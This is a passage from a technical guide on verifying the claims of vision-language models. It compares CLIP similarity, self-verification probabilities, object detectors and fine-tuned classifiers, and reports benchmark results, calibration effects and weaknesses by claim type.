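CLIP's high figures for "left of" and "on" are misleading, because it scores captions with those prepositions higher whatever the picture shows. Flipping the photograph horizontally is one way to expose this for left and right. CLIP's average over all prepositions was 51.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Newer encoders are no better on CompoSET's spatial edits, where none of the 14 encoders for which Delisle and Perona give results by type exceeds 1.0%.

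### Actions

Wrong actions are easier to detect. Riding a bicycle and repairing one, for example, involve different postures and often different places, and these differences help to separate captions during training. On CompoSET's action edits, CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 7.9% and the largest SigLIP 2 scores 48.8%, its best result on any type of edit. But these edits also change far more of the picture than most other edits do, 21% to 31% of the pixels.

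The similarity score is poor at detecting errors about who does what to whom. "The dog chases the boy" and "The boy chases the dog" contain the same people, animals and actions, so either caption would be equally easy to tell apart from the others in a batch. No encoder with published results exceeds 3.0% on edits that swap roles, even though these edits change about as many pixels as edits that change the action. There are only 45 role-swap items, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

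### Counts

The similarity score often misses wrong counts, such as "three pigeons" for the street photograph, which shows two. Training rarely requires the encoder to count, because even if a batch contains another photograph of pigeons, the two photographs usually differ in some other way. Udandarao and colleagues report that CLIP scores between 57.5% and 62.5% on the counting tests in VALSE, another benchmark with one true and one false caption, where guessing gives 50%. The largest SigLIP 2 scores 5.3% on CompoSET's changed counts. Crops don't help, because a crop may contain one pigeon or both, so you can't reliably infer the total from the best-scoring crop. In the experiment by Miranda and colleagues, CLIP's score on quantities fell from 3.5% to 2.1% with crops.

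### Negation

The similarity score can miss errors in negation. "There is a dog" and "There is no dog" have opposite meanings but nearly the same words, and web captions seldom mention what a picture lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of the captions in pretraining data contain negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that such captions often don't fit their images. The encoder therefore learns to associate "dog" with pictures of dogs but has few reliable examples from which to learn "no".

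Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, gave encoders an image and four statements, one of them true. On VOC2007 photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the true statement named objects that were present, but only 3% of the time when it said that something was absent. Guessing would have given 25%. The encoders often chose false statements such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture with a dog, presumably because the word "dog" raised the score. Larger CLIP models and SigLIP did no better.

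Recent CLIP-style models still handle negation poorly. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that large CLIP and SigLIP models embed affirmed and negated captions almost identically, and *HANCLIP* (2026) finds many modern models near chance on negated queries. CompoSET removes an object and adds a phrase such as "but no glass bottle of water" to the longer captions. The largest SigLIP 2 model scores 1.0% on these edits.

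A verifier can avoid the word "no" in "There is no dog" by scoring "There is a dog" and treating a low score as support for the original claim. This check is only as reliable as the encoder's detection of dogs, and the threshold must be strict enough that a low score establishes that no dog is present. Medical reports need particular care because they often list conditions that a scan does not show. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two medical encoders on chest X-rays. Accuracy fell by 15.8% for one and 33.2% for the other when the choice was between a condition and its negation instead of between two conditions.

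### Text in the image and fine-grained categories

The similarity score can miss errors in reading text, since "The sign says OPEN" and "The sign says CLOSED" may describe almost identical photographs. Web captions sometimes repeat words visible in the picture, so an encoder can learn to read a little, but it rarely needs the exact wording to find the right caption. In the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues reported 88% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, lower than that of a simple classifier working on the raw pixels.

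Fine-grained categories, such as "a herring gull" and "a common gull", pose a similar problem. If a training batch contains only one photograph of a gull, the encoder can match it to its caption without distinguishing the species. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at telling apart car models, aircraft variants and flower species, compared with models built for those tasks. Encoders newer than the 2021 one they tested may do better, but a builder should test them on the categories that matter before relying on them.

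The errors described so far are accidental, but anyone who controls the image or the text can also craft an input that raises the score of a false claim.

### Token confidence as an alternative

A system could also use the generator's own word probabilities instead of one matching score for the whole caption. An older result seemed to favour this. In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, Petryk, Whitehead and colleagues used OFA, a model that can both write captions and judge whether an image and a text match. They fine-tuned it on captioning, fed it an image with a proposed caption and averaged the probabilities of the caption's tokens. This gave an image score of 27% on Winoground, compared with 10.25% using OFA's matching score. The reason may be that captioning trains the model on every word, while matching trains it on the caption as a whole.

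The result is weaker evidence about run-time verifiers than the two figures suggest. Guessing gives 25% and people get 88.5%. The matching score came from OFA itself, not from a CLIP-style encoder's cosine similarity. The image score also measures how well a model chooses an image, which a verifier never has to do. On the text score, token confidence got 29.25%, slightly below matching at 30.75%.

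Petryk and colleagues also used both scores to choose among 25 candidate captions for each COCO image, which is closer to a verifier's job. Without re-ranking, 2.79% of captions mentioned an absent object. Re-ranking by the matching score reduced this to 2.57%, and re-ranking by token confidence on the object words reduced it to 1.81%.

Delisle and Perona found some support for using token probabilities in a newer model, Qwen2-VL 7B. On 200 CompoSET items, it chose the right caption for both images 36.5% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the best encoder on the full set. It scored only 0.5% at choosing between images. But token probabilities have their own weakness as a check, because a word that comes from language habits rather than the image also gets a high probability.

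### When generator and verifier miss the same thing

When a generator and its verifier share an image encoder, both may miss the same detail. Suppose two photographs show the same dog, facing left in one and right in the other, and the encoder gives them almost the same vectors. The generator may guess the direction wrongly, and the verifier will have no basis for rejecting the answer. The MMVP benchmark consists of such pairs, which CLIP encodes almost identically despite differences that are obvious to people. According to Delisle and Perona, the benchmark's creators found that generators built on CLIP also failed on these pairs.

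Even when the verifier and the generator share an encoder, the verifier may miss a small detail that the generator detects, because the verifier usually has only one vector for the whole image. It may then reject a true claim.

Using a different encoder for the verifier may not help much. Delisle and Perona ranked their 80 scenes by difficulty for each encoder and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.62 for encoders from the same family and 0.55 for encoders from different families. Seventeen scenes were hard for at least half of the encoders. These comparisons don't directly measure how often a generator and its verifier fail together, but they suggest that much of the overlap in their failures would remain.

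### Where a veto is reasonable

The table gives a judgement for each claim type and, where available, the CompoSET group score of the largest SigLIP 2 model. Even the favourable judgements assume a threshold fitted to labelled examples, because most of these tests used relative scores.

| Claim type | Example of a pair to separate | SigLIP 2 score (guessing: 16.7%) | Can a veto be trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
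| Kind of object | A dog / a cat on the sofa | 29.7% | Often, if the object is large and central; less so for a plausible extra object |
| Colour | A grey / black cat | 36.2% | With care, if nothing else in the picture has the claimed colour |
| Material | A wooden / metal chair | 13.7% | No |
| Which object has which colour | Grey cat, black laptop / black cat, grey laptop | 3.5% | No; crops may help |
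| Spatial relation | A mug left / right of a plate | 0.3% | No |
| Action | A woman riding / repairing a bicycle | 48.8% | With care |
| Who does what to whom | Dog chases boy / boy chases dog | 3.0% | No |
| Count | Two / three pigeons | 5.3% | No |
| Negation | A dog / no dog | 1.0% | No; score the positive claim and reverse the decision |
| Text in the image | A sign saying OPEN / CLOSED | Not tested | No; use a text-recognition tool |
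| Fine-grained category | A herring gull / a common gull | Not tested | Only after a test on the same categories |

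## Testing the verifier on the system's own claims and against other checkers

The benchmarks in the previous section use errors that researchers wrote or selected. A deployed verifier has to catch the errors its generator makes, and these can change with each new version of the generator. A builder should therefore test the verifier on that generator's output before relying on it, and compare it with other ways of checking the same claims.

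### How to run the test

The first step is to run the generator on a few hundred images like those users will send, with the prompts the product will use. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, asked four generators to describe each of 500 COCO photographs in detail.

The next step is to split the output into claims with the same splitter the live system uses. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tell their splitter to put one fact in each claim, replace pronouns and leave out remarks that no image could settle, such as "a serene backdrop". They also tell it to remove hedges, so "possibly a cup" becomes "There is a cup", which can turn a reasonable guess into a false claim.

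Someone then has to label each claim as true or false by looking at the image. Most studies give this job to a large model and have people check a sample. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, and two people independently labelled 1,182 of the claims. The agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), was 0.85. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for two of their three tasks, and one person who reviewed 372 claims agreed with 86.0% of its labels. Some of that agreement is luck, because two labellers who guessed would agree about half the time on these claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

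$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result was 0.71. In *HALP* (2026), a GPT-4 judge did better, matching the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples.

Labelling errors matter because they hide part of what a verifier can do. If true and false claims are equally common and the labeller gets a share *e* of them wrong at random, then

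$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - 2e)(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With 14% of the labels wrong, a verifier with a real AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.72.

The last step is to compute the AUROC separately for each type of claim, because a pooled AUROC can be misleading. Suppose a sample has 100 claims about objects, 10 of them false, and 100 claims about counts, 50 of them false. If every object claim scores higher than every count claim, but the scores are random within each type, the pooled AUROC is 0.74 even though the verifier cannot tell a true count from a false one. Computing the AUROC by type requires a type label for every claim, true or false, but Li and colleagues' labels give a type only to errors.

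Reporting separate figures for each claim type requires a large sample. With 50 true and 50 false claims of one type, an AUROC of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.11, so it could be due to chance. The margin is usually wider when several claims come from the same image, and resampling whole images instead of single claims accounts for this. Enough false claims are harder to collect when the generator makes few errors. Li and colleagues' figures imply that only about 5% of GPT-4o-mini's claims were false, so it would take about 1,000 claims to find 50 errors of all types together.

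A detector's performance also depends on the subject of the images. *HALP* tested a detector that reads the generator's internal state before the generator writes anything. Its AUROC ranged from 0.456 to 0.863 across eight application domains and was lowest in the domain with the most errors.

### CLIP on claims from older and newer generators

In September 2026, Atabuzzaman and colleagues published the most direct test of CLIP on real claims, comparing four scores. The first column of the table below is the cosine from CLIP ViT-L/14. Token probability is the average probability that the generator gives to the words of the claim. Layer stability compares the generator's hidden states (the vectors inside the network) in its middle and late layers, on the theory that they differ more when the model makes something up.

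The last score is the self-verification probability. The system shows the generator the image and the claim, asks whether the claim is true, and reads the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$S = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The photographs are the COCO images that Li and colleagues used. The fine-grained task has 516 pictures, one for each category in three collections of birds, cars and dogs. The documents are 500 scanned receipts. All figures are AUROCs.

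| Task | Generator | CLIP | Token probability | Layer stability | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.819 |
| Photographs | Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.523 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.763 |
| Photographs | Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.716 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.527 | 0.739 |
| Photographs | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.516 | 0.605 | 0.566 | 0.699 |
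| Birds, cars, dogs | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.536 | 0.765 |
| Birds, cars, dogs | Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.536 | 0.583 | 0.530 | 0.770 |
| Receipts | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.493 | 0.575 | 0.728 |
| Receipts | Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.597 | 0.537 | 0.530 | 0.677 |

CLIP scores carry some information about LLaVA-1.5's errors but almost none about the errors of the four newer generators on photographs. For the two Qwen models, the average scores of true and false claims did not differ significantly. This is a serious problem for the method because much of the encouraging evidence for it, including the sentence-level detection results of Deng and colleagues, comes from LLaVA-1.5 and other models of its time. Self-verification performed best in every row.

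The study tested only the original CLIP, and a newer encoder such as SigLIP 2 might do better. Atabuzzaman and colleagues attribute their COCO labels to Li and colleagues, whose study did not include the Qwen models, so it is unclear where the labels for the two Qwen rows came from.

CLIP reads text poorly, so it is surprising that it scored higher on Phi-3.5's claims about receipts than on those about photographs. It may not be reading the receipts at all. General claims such as "This is a printed receipt" are nearly always true and resemble web captions, while claims about a date or a total are more often wrong and don't resemble captions. This difference would raise the pooled AUROC as described above, and separate AUROCs for each type of claim would show whether it does.

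### Why the score stopped working

Li and colleagues noticed that CLIP helped less with newer generators and suggested that this was because those generators make longer, more detailed claims. Another explanation is that newer generators make subtler errors. If they rarely mention a dog that isn't there but still miscount pigeons, most of their remaining errors are the kinds CLIP misses.

The average scores suggest that the gap between true and false claims narrowed mainly because the newer generators' errors are subtler and fit the pictures better, rather than because of length. On photographs, false claims averaged 0.191 for LLaVA-1.5 and between 0.201 and 0.207 for the four newer generators. True claims stayed close to LLaVA-1.5's 0.211, averaging between 0.204 and 0.210. Longer texts tend to score higher, so if length were the main cause, the scores of true claims should have risen too.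 This isn't conclusive, because extra detail could raise a score while a mismatch lowers it.

Label errors probably contributed. When few claims are false, a few mislabelled true claims can make up much of the "false" group. If 8% of claims were false and the labeller got 5% of all claims wrong, nearly two-fifths of the claims labelled false would be true. That would lower an AUROC of 0.631 to about 0.58, but not to 0.52. Self-verification still reached about 0.70 or more with the same labels.

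A few cheap experiments could separate these explanations:

- Compare the AUROC for the same type of claim across generators. If CLIP does as well on Qwen3-VL's false objects as on LLaVA-1.5's, the mix of errors has changed.
- Rewrite every claim as a short caption with a single splitter, and score it again. If the AUROC recovers, length was the problem.
- Take true claims from a newer generator and replace one object with something plainly absent, keeping the length the same. If CLIP catches these, it can cope with the longer wording.

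If the verifier fails because claims are too long, splitting them better can fix the problem, but subtler errors call for a different encoder or a different kind of checker.

### How many answers survive the check

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also report that, on photographs, the system deleted every claim in 30% to 65% of responses when it used CLIP scores and in 0% to 25% when it used self-verification scores. However, the CLIP and self-verification figures don't all come from the same test. For LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.2, the error rates and detection rates in the CLIP rows match, to three decimal places, those Li and colleagues had published for their own method, ConfLVLM.

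ConfLVLM limits the share of responses that contain any error, while the newer method limits the average share of wrong claims per response. A response with one wrong claim out of ten counts as 1 under ConfLVLM and as 0.1 under the newer method. CLIP therefore had to meet a stricter standard in ConfLVLM, which would raise abstention whatever score the system used. However, the newer method has a safety margin that makes its limit stricter too. With 400 calibration responses, a threshold passed the 10% limit only if the average share of wrong claims was below 4.6%.

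A fairer comparison is possible only for LLaVA-1.5, because the other generators lack a comparable figure. Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that 91% of its responses contained no wrong claim after self-verification, compared with 90% for ConfLVLM with CLIP. ConfLVLM counts empty responses as correct. If the self-verification figure does too, about 12% of non-empty responses contained an error with self-verification, compared with about 24% with CLIP. Self-verification also left fewer responses empty (25% compared with 57%), so its advantage on this generator looks real.

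In its headline result, ConfLVLM removed 95.3% of LLaVA-1.5's false claims, but the reported figures imply that it also removed about nine-tenths of all the claims. Only 34.3% of the claims it removed were false, compared with about 33% of all the claims before removal. On Llama-3.2, its choice of which claims to remove was almost no better than random.

CLIP left fewer empty responses than self-verification in one case, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of birds, cars and dogs. The system abstained on 61% of them with CLIP and 78% with self-verification, although self-verification had the higher AUROC. This is probably because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a strict filter depends on the highest-scoring false claims. If LLaVA-1.5 names the wrong species and also gives a high Yes probability when asked about it, the threshold has to rise above that claim's score, and the filter then removes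 many true claims too. On the same pictures, the system abstained on 63% of Phi-3.5's descriptions with CLIP and only 8% with self-verification.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tested how labeling errors affect the threshold. They flipped a random share of the calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5's claims about photographs, chose a new threshold, and tested it against the original test labels.

| Labels flipped | Threshold | Average share of wrong claims | Empty responses |
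|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | 0.964 | Under 0.1% | 77.1% |

Random label errors made the system more cautious because they made the generator look worse than it was. This hurts performance substantially even at a 5% error rate, which is well below the 14% disagreement between GPT-5.4 and the human reviewer on the other two tasks. Systematic errors could be more dangerous, because a labelling model that tends to accept the same plausible falsehoods as the generator would make the threshold too low. The flipping test does not cover that case.

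### Should the generator check itself?

Self-verification had a higher AUROC than CLIP for every generator and task that Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested, which is the strongest argument for it. The generator receives the image as many vectors instead of one, and it can process negation and word order better than a CLIP text encoder. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) found something similar on LLaVA-1.5. A check by the generator, designed to reduce the influence of language priors, separated real from invented objects better than CLIPScore, whether CLIPScore used whole sentences or single object names. The generator's original word probabilities separated them poorly.

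A system that reads only the model's yes/no answer, and not its probability, loses much of the useful information. In the study by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, the average self-verification probability for false claims was between 0.58 and 0.77, depending on the generator and task, so a plain yes/no question would have passed many of them. In an extreme case from *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), a vision-language model answered yes to all 40 claims, including deliberately false ones. It confirmed that "the car in the video" was blue when the frame came from an animated film with no car in it.

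This limits self-verification with commercial models that don't return probabilities. An outside checker needs only the image and the text. Without probabilities, a builder could ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers disagree. In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) tested several such measures on medical images, although some also use token probabilities. They sampled answers to the original image and to distorted copies and grouped the answers by meaning. About 10 to 15 samples of each kind worked well, so one question needs 21 to 31 answers, including the original answer. How well the method detected errors also depended on the generator.

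The other argument for an outside checker is that a generator may repeat its mistake when it checks its own answer. *PROVE* (2026), which tested a method for checking answers about medical images, found that every model was worst at checking its own output. The pooled AUROC was 0.726 when models checked their own answers and 0.821 when a different model checked them. GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, while the Claude, Gemini and Qwen models reached 0.642 to 0.648 on theirs. The outside checkers were large vision-language models, so the result supports using a second model but doesn't show that CLIP is good enough to be that model.

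*CLOSE* (2026) found that the generator's hidden states contain information that its yes/no answer leaves out. It sorted objects mentioned by Qwen3-VL 8B into six groups with similar Yes probabilities. Within these groups, the AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 using the Yes probability alone, and from 0.60 to 0.90 with the hidden states added. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) used attention patterns to detect false objects in LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions, with an AUROC of 0.766. Both methods need access to the generator's internals.

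Li and colleagues found that small specialist encoders were often better than large generators at checking claims. BiomedCLIP on chest X-rays and LayoutLMv3, a document encoder, on receipts both let them keep more claims than the generator's scores did. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because those scores were the probabilities of the words in the claim, and Li and colleagues did not ask the generator whether the claim was true. For a specialist subject, it would be worth testing a specialist encoder directly against self-verification.

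### Other checkers and what they cost

| Checker | What it needs | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style encoder | Image and text | One short text pass per claim | Near chance on photograph claims from the newer generators tested |
| Self-verification probability | The generator's output probabilities | One generator pass per claim | Can repeat the generator's mistake |
| Repeated sampling | Many answers from the generator | 21 to 31 answers per question in *HEDGE* | Misses errors that recur in every answer |
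| Object detector | Image and a list of objects | A detector run on each image | Mostly limited to whether objects are present |
| Larger judge model | Image and text | A call to a large model | Expensive, and it can also hallucinate |
| Likelihood with and without the image | Generator probabilities for a given text and a blank image | Two scoring passes per sentence | No published AUROC from its main test |

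Self-verification and CLIP both need one pass per claim, but CLIP needs much less compute when a response contains many claims, because a generator with 7 billion parameters is dozens of times larger than CLIP's text network. Atabuzzaman and colleagues describe the compute required as comparable because the number of passes is the same.

An object detector also works with closed generators, and it shows where in the image it found the object. In *Visual Fact Checker*, Ge, Zeng and colleagues have a language model list the objects in a caption, run a detector that accepts free-text object names, and remove the objects the detector doesn't find. This check is only as reliable as the detector. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a detector's confidence is not the probability that an object is present,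 and that a single threshold doesn't account for how the query's wording affects the result.

Li and colleagues compared ConfLVLM with Woodpecker, which relies on a detector, on 100 images. Woodpecker removed only 59.1% of false claims and left 41% of responses free of errors. The researchers partly blame the detector, which found objects that weren't there. ConfLVLM did better on both measures but also removed most true claims, so the comparison doesn't show which system gives users more correct information.

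A larger vision-language model can judge all types of claim. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o answered questions that checked explanations against images, and three experts rated 95.0% of its answers correct. Smaller open models also worked as replacements. That accuracy doesn't measure how many false claims the judge would catch, because a judge can score well by always answering yes if most claims are true. A builder who tests a judge also needs labels from people or from a different model, since a judge will agree with labels it wrote itself.

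The likelihood test asks how much the image raises the probability of a sentence. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, score a sentence *c* twice, once with the real image *I* and once with a blank input *I*₀ made of zeros:

$$E(c) = \frac{\log p(c \mid I, x, h) - \log p(c \mid I_0, x, h)}{|c|}$$

Here *x* is the request, *h* is the preceding text and |*c*| is the number of tokens in the sentence. If "A bowl of fruit stands next to the laptop" is about as likely without the photograph as with it, the score is near zero and the sentence probably comes from language patterns. The system always keeps the first sentence, then deletes the first later sentence that scores below a threshold and everything after it.

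On LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the share of captions with an absent object from 21.9% to 10.9% and took 1.49 times as long as ordinary generation. But it also cut 92% of the captions short, reducing the average length from 63 to 31 tokens. Later sentences contain more errors, so cutting captions would help even if the score were useless. Han and colleagues found a false object in 6.7% of first sentences that mentioned objects and 10.5% of second ones. Their system kept an average of 1.46 sentences. Keeping the first sentence every time and the second in a random 46% of captions would leave an error in roughly 11% of captions, about the same as the reported result. Comparing the system with random cuts to the same length would show whether the score adds anything.

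Li and colleagues had already tried a similar ratio, without dividing by length, as a score for single claims. On LLaVA-1.5, they could keep more claims with CLIP at the same guarantee level, but its advantage was smaller or absent on the other generators. Han and colleagues also adapted their test to yes/no questions about objects, where shorter captions can't explain an improvement. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.4% when the absent objects were chosen at random. It fell from 83.5% to 81.0% when the absent objects were ones that often appear alongside those in the picture, which generators are most likely to invent.

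## Training an encoder or a small classifier to spot false claims

Off-the-shelf CLIP did little better than chance on newer generators' claims about photographs, so a builder may want to train the verifier. Leaving the encoder unchanged and training a small classifier on its vectors takes the least work. Fine-tuning the encoder on hard negatives, which are captions that are almost right, takes more. Training a model that also marks where in the image a finding should be takes the most. All three approaches need many labeled false claims. Real ones are slow to collect, so researchers mostly make artificial ones, which a model can learn to recognize without checking the image.

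### Small classifiers on a frozen encoder

The simplest design concatenates the image and text vectors and trains a linear classifier on the result. *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports* (Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues, 2023) uses this design to check chest X-ray reports. Its CLIP model, which had already been trained further on X-rays and reports, produces 512 numbers for the image and 512 for a sentence. A linear support vector machine (SVM) takes all 1,024 numbers and labels the sentence real or fake. The researchers made the fakes from genuine Indiana University reports by adding a finding, exchanging one finding for another, or reversing one, such as changing "There is pneumothorax" (air around the lung) to "There is no pneumothorax".

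The checker reached an accuracy of 84.2% and an AUROC of 0.87. However, 72% of the test sentences were real, so answering "real" every time would have scored 72%. There is also a problem with the design, because a linear classifier on joined vectors cannot compare a sentence with an image. Its score is

$$s(v, c) = w_v \cdot v + w_c \cdot c + b$$

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. For a given image, the first term is the same whatever the sentence, so the classifier ranks sentences in the same order for every patient. If "There is pneumothorax" scores higher than "There is no pneumothorax" on one X-ray, it does so on all of them.

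The checker's accuracy must therefore come from patterns in the sentences and the images taken separately. The way Mahmood and colleagues made the fakes probably created such patterns. Their program added a finding by picking one at random and then choosing a sentence that mentioned it, so rare findings would be more common in the fakes than in genuine reports. Neural networks can compare the two vectors, but the ones they tried performed about as well as the SVM, perhaps because these networks relied on the same patterns.

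A cheap remedy is to give the classifier the products of matching entries in the two vectors:

$$s(v, c) = \sum_{k=1}^{512} w_k v_k c_k + b$$

If both vectors have length 1 and all the weights are equal, this ranks claims exactly as the ordinary similarity score does. Training can then give more weight to the entries that best separate true claims from false ones.

Mahmood and colleagues also used their checker to delete sentences from reports, and they claimed a quality improvement of about 16%. To get this figure, they added the reports that moved closer to the radiologist's version to those that stayed the same, subtracted those that moved further away, and divided by the total. The figure is misleading because a checker that never deleted anything would score 100%. Of 198 reports from a real report generator, 60 improved and 83 got worse.

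In *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on a frozen CLIP encoder to detect false captions. They used about 30,000 image-caption pairs and kept 2,848 for testing. Their simplest network combines the image and text vectors and passes them through several layers. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 84.9% for object errors, 77.8% for attributes and 70.3% for relations. A more elaborate version, which draws on both encoders in several stages, reached 86.5%, 80.7% and 75.5% with only 5.8 million trained parameters. But the language model Llama 3 wrote the false captions for both training and testing, so a text-only baseline is needed to show how much of this performance comes from checking the image.

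The trained classifier helped much less on real captions, where most of the improvement came from the ordinary similarity score. Zhao and colleagues used the scores as feedback to adjust LLaVA and InstructBLIP as the two generators described 1,004 test images. With LLaVA, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 36.4% to 31.6% with the similarity score alone, and to 30.8% when they added the classifier's score. With InstructBLIP, the share fell from 38.2% to 33.2% with the similarity score alone, and to 31.6% with both.

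### How to make false claims

To make false captions for training, researchers usually start with a true caption and insert, swap or remove something. For "A man sits at a kitchen table with a laptop", an insertion might add "and a bowl of fruit", and a swap might replace the laptop with a typewriter. Removing the laptop gives "A man sits at a kitchen table", which is less complete but still true. An encoder trained to reject captions like this last one learns to prefer complete descriptions, which is a bad preference for a verifier that scores short claims one at a time.

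Artificial errors can also differ from a generator's real ones in several ways:

- The edits may leave clues in the wording, as they did in SugarCrepe.
- A random swap is often less plausible than a real error.
- Simple edits mostly change objects, while newer generators may make more errors of other kinds.
- An edited caption usually has one error, while a real description may have none or several.

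People can write the errors instead. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) asked writers to put deliberate mistakes in their answers to questions about images, and compared 1,600 of these answers with 18,400 outputs from five vision-language models. The human answers more often contained exactly one false passage. Annotators also agreed more about them, which may mean that the errors were more obvious than the models' errors. Mickus and colleagues still conclude that human-written errors are a workable substitute for model errors when testing detectors. Human-written errors don't become outdated when a new generator appears, and writers can produce enough of the rarer kinds, such as misread text and wrong counts. The study only covers testing, though, and these errors might be less suitable for training.

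*HalluGen* (2025) gives an idea of how much performance can drop on real errors, although it deals with image restoration rather than text. A detector trained on artificial errors had an AUROC of 0.91 on one type of held-out artificial error, 0.77 on another, and 0.73 on the output of real restoration systems.

### Fine-tuning with hard negatives

Ordinary CLIP training compares an image's caption with the captions of other images, which are mostly easy to reject. Hard-negative training adds *K* false versions of the image's own caption, written *h* below, to the options:

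$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(t \cos(v_i, c_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(t \cos(v_i, c_j)) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(t \cos(v_i, h_{ik}))}$$

Suppose the true caption about the man and his laptop scores 0.251, the other captions in the batch score about 0.10, and the multiplier *t* is 100. The loss is then close to zero, so the encoder learns almost nothing from this image. Adding the false caption with the bowl of fruit, which scores 0.256, raises the loss to 0.97. Training can then reduce the loss only by lowering the false caption's score relative to the true caption's.

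*Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) adds two terms to a loss of this kind. One pushes the true caption's score above those of all the wrong captions by a set margin. The other pushes the scores of the false versions above those of captions from unrelated images, because a false version is still partly right. The extra terms made little difference, raising the smaller encoder's score on the researchers' benchmark from 80.1% to 82.5%.

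That benchmark is OHD-Caps, which gives the encoder one correct caption and 27 altered ones for each image. GPT-4 made 21 of the altered captions by inserting one to three absent objects. These were random objects, objects common in the dataset, or objects that often appear with those in the picture. For the other six, GPT-4 removed one or two objects from the caption, or changed another detail if the caption didn't mention those objects. The benchmark has 500 images from each of three collections, and random guessing would pick the correct caption 3.6% of the time.

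| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30K | NoCaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.2% | 17.6% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 26.0% | 27.0% | 16.8% | 23.3% |
| CE-CLIP | 52.8% | 40.8% | 23.4% | 39.0% |
| ViT-B/32 after fine-tuning | 80.4% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| ViT-L/14 after fine-tuning | 87.0% | 91.0% | 88.4% | 88.8% |

CE-CLIP, whose hard negatives came from COCO captions, did much worse on NoCaps than on COCO. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had partly memorized the correct COCO captions. They trained their own encoders on 8,000 images each from COCO and Flickr30K, and these did just as well on NoCaps, which has objects that COCO lacks. This is good evidence that the encoders hadn't simply memorized captions or object names.

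The encoders could be relying on clues in the wording, since GPT-4 altered the captions in both the training and test sets. Training on just 160 images raised the larger encoder's score from about 20% to 60%. That is too few images to learn much about what objects look like. The encoder may have learned to use information it already had, which would fit the gains Oh and Hwang got from noun scores without any training. Or it may have learned to recognize GPT-4's edits. Running the test without the images would help separate these explanations.

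Fine-tuning also changed which mistakes the encoder made. Oh and Hwang found that the fine-tuned version tended to choose captions with the wrong objects rather than extra ones. In their example, it chose a caption about a woman playing frisbee with two dogs, although the picture shows her with two children and a tennis racquet. The change may have occurred because most of the altered captions in training had extra objects.

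The larger encoder also lost some general ability. Its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 72.8% on ImageNet, a standard set of everyday categories, and from 52.4% to 43.6% on traffic signs.

### Whether the gain carries over to real output

Liu and colleagues replaced the image encoder inside LLaVA-1.5 with their fine-tuned encoder and retrained the generator, but they did not test the encoder as a verifier of real output. With the new encoder, the share of descriptions of COCO images that mentioned an absent object fell only from 56.4% to 55.0%. The improvement was larger on yes/no questions, with accuracy on AMBER, a separate benchmark, rising from 74.3% to 80.2%.

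The paper reports that LLaVA's accuracy on questions about COCO objects fell from 85.4% with the original encoder to 81.2% with the new one, but this is probably a misprint. Half the questions are about objects that are present, so the reported precision of 90.9% and recall of 85.1% imply an accuracy of about 88.3%, which would be an improvement. Oh and Hwang cite the reported drop as a reason for doubt.

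Neither result shows how well the encoder would separate a generator's true claims from its false ones. To find out, a builder would have to compare the AUROC on the generator's own claims before and after fine-tuning.

### Chest X-ray checkers that locate the finding

A specialist encoder such as BiomedCLIP can filter claims about X-rays without further training, but its similarity score doesn't show where a finding should be. In *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024) replaced the 2023 checker with one that also predicts the location. They note that the old checker judged whole sentences, so one false finding could cause the system to delete several true ones. They add that it depended on the style of the reports it had trained on, so it might not work on a generator that worded the same findings differently.

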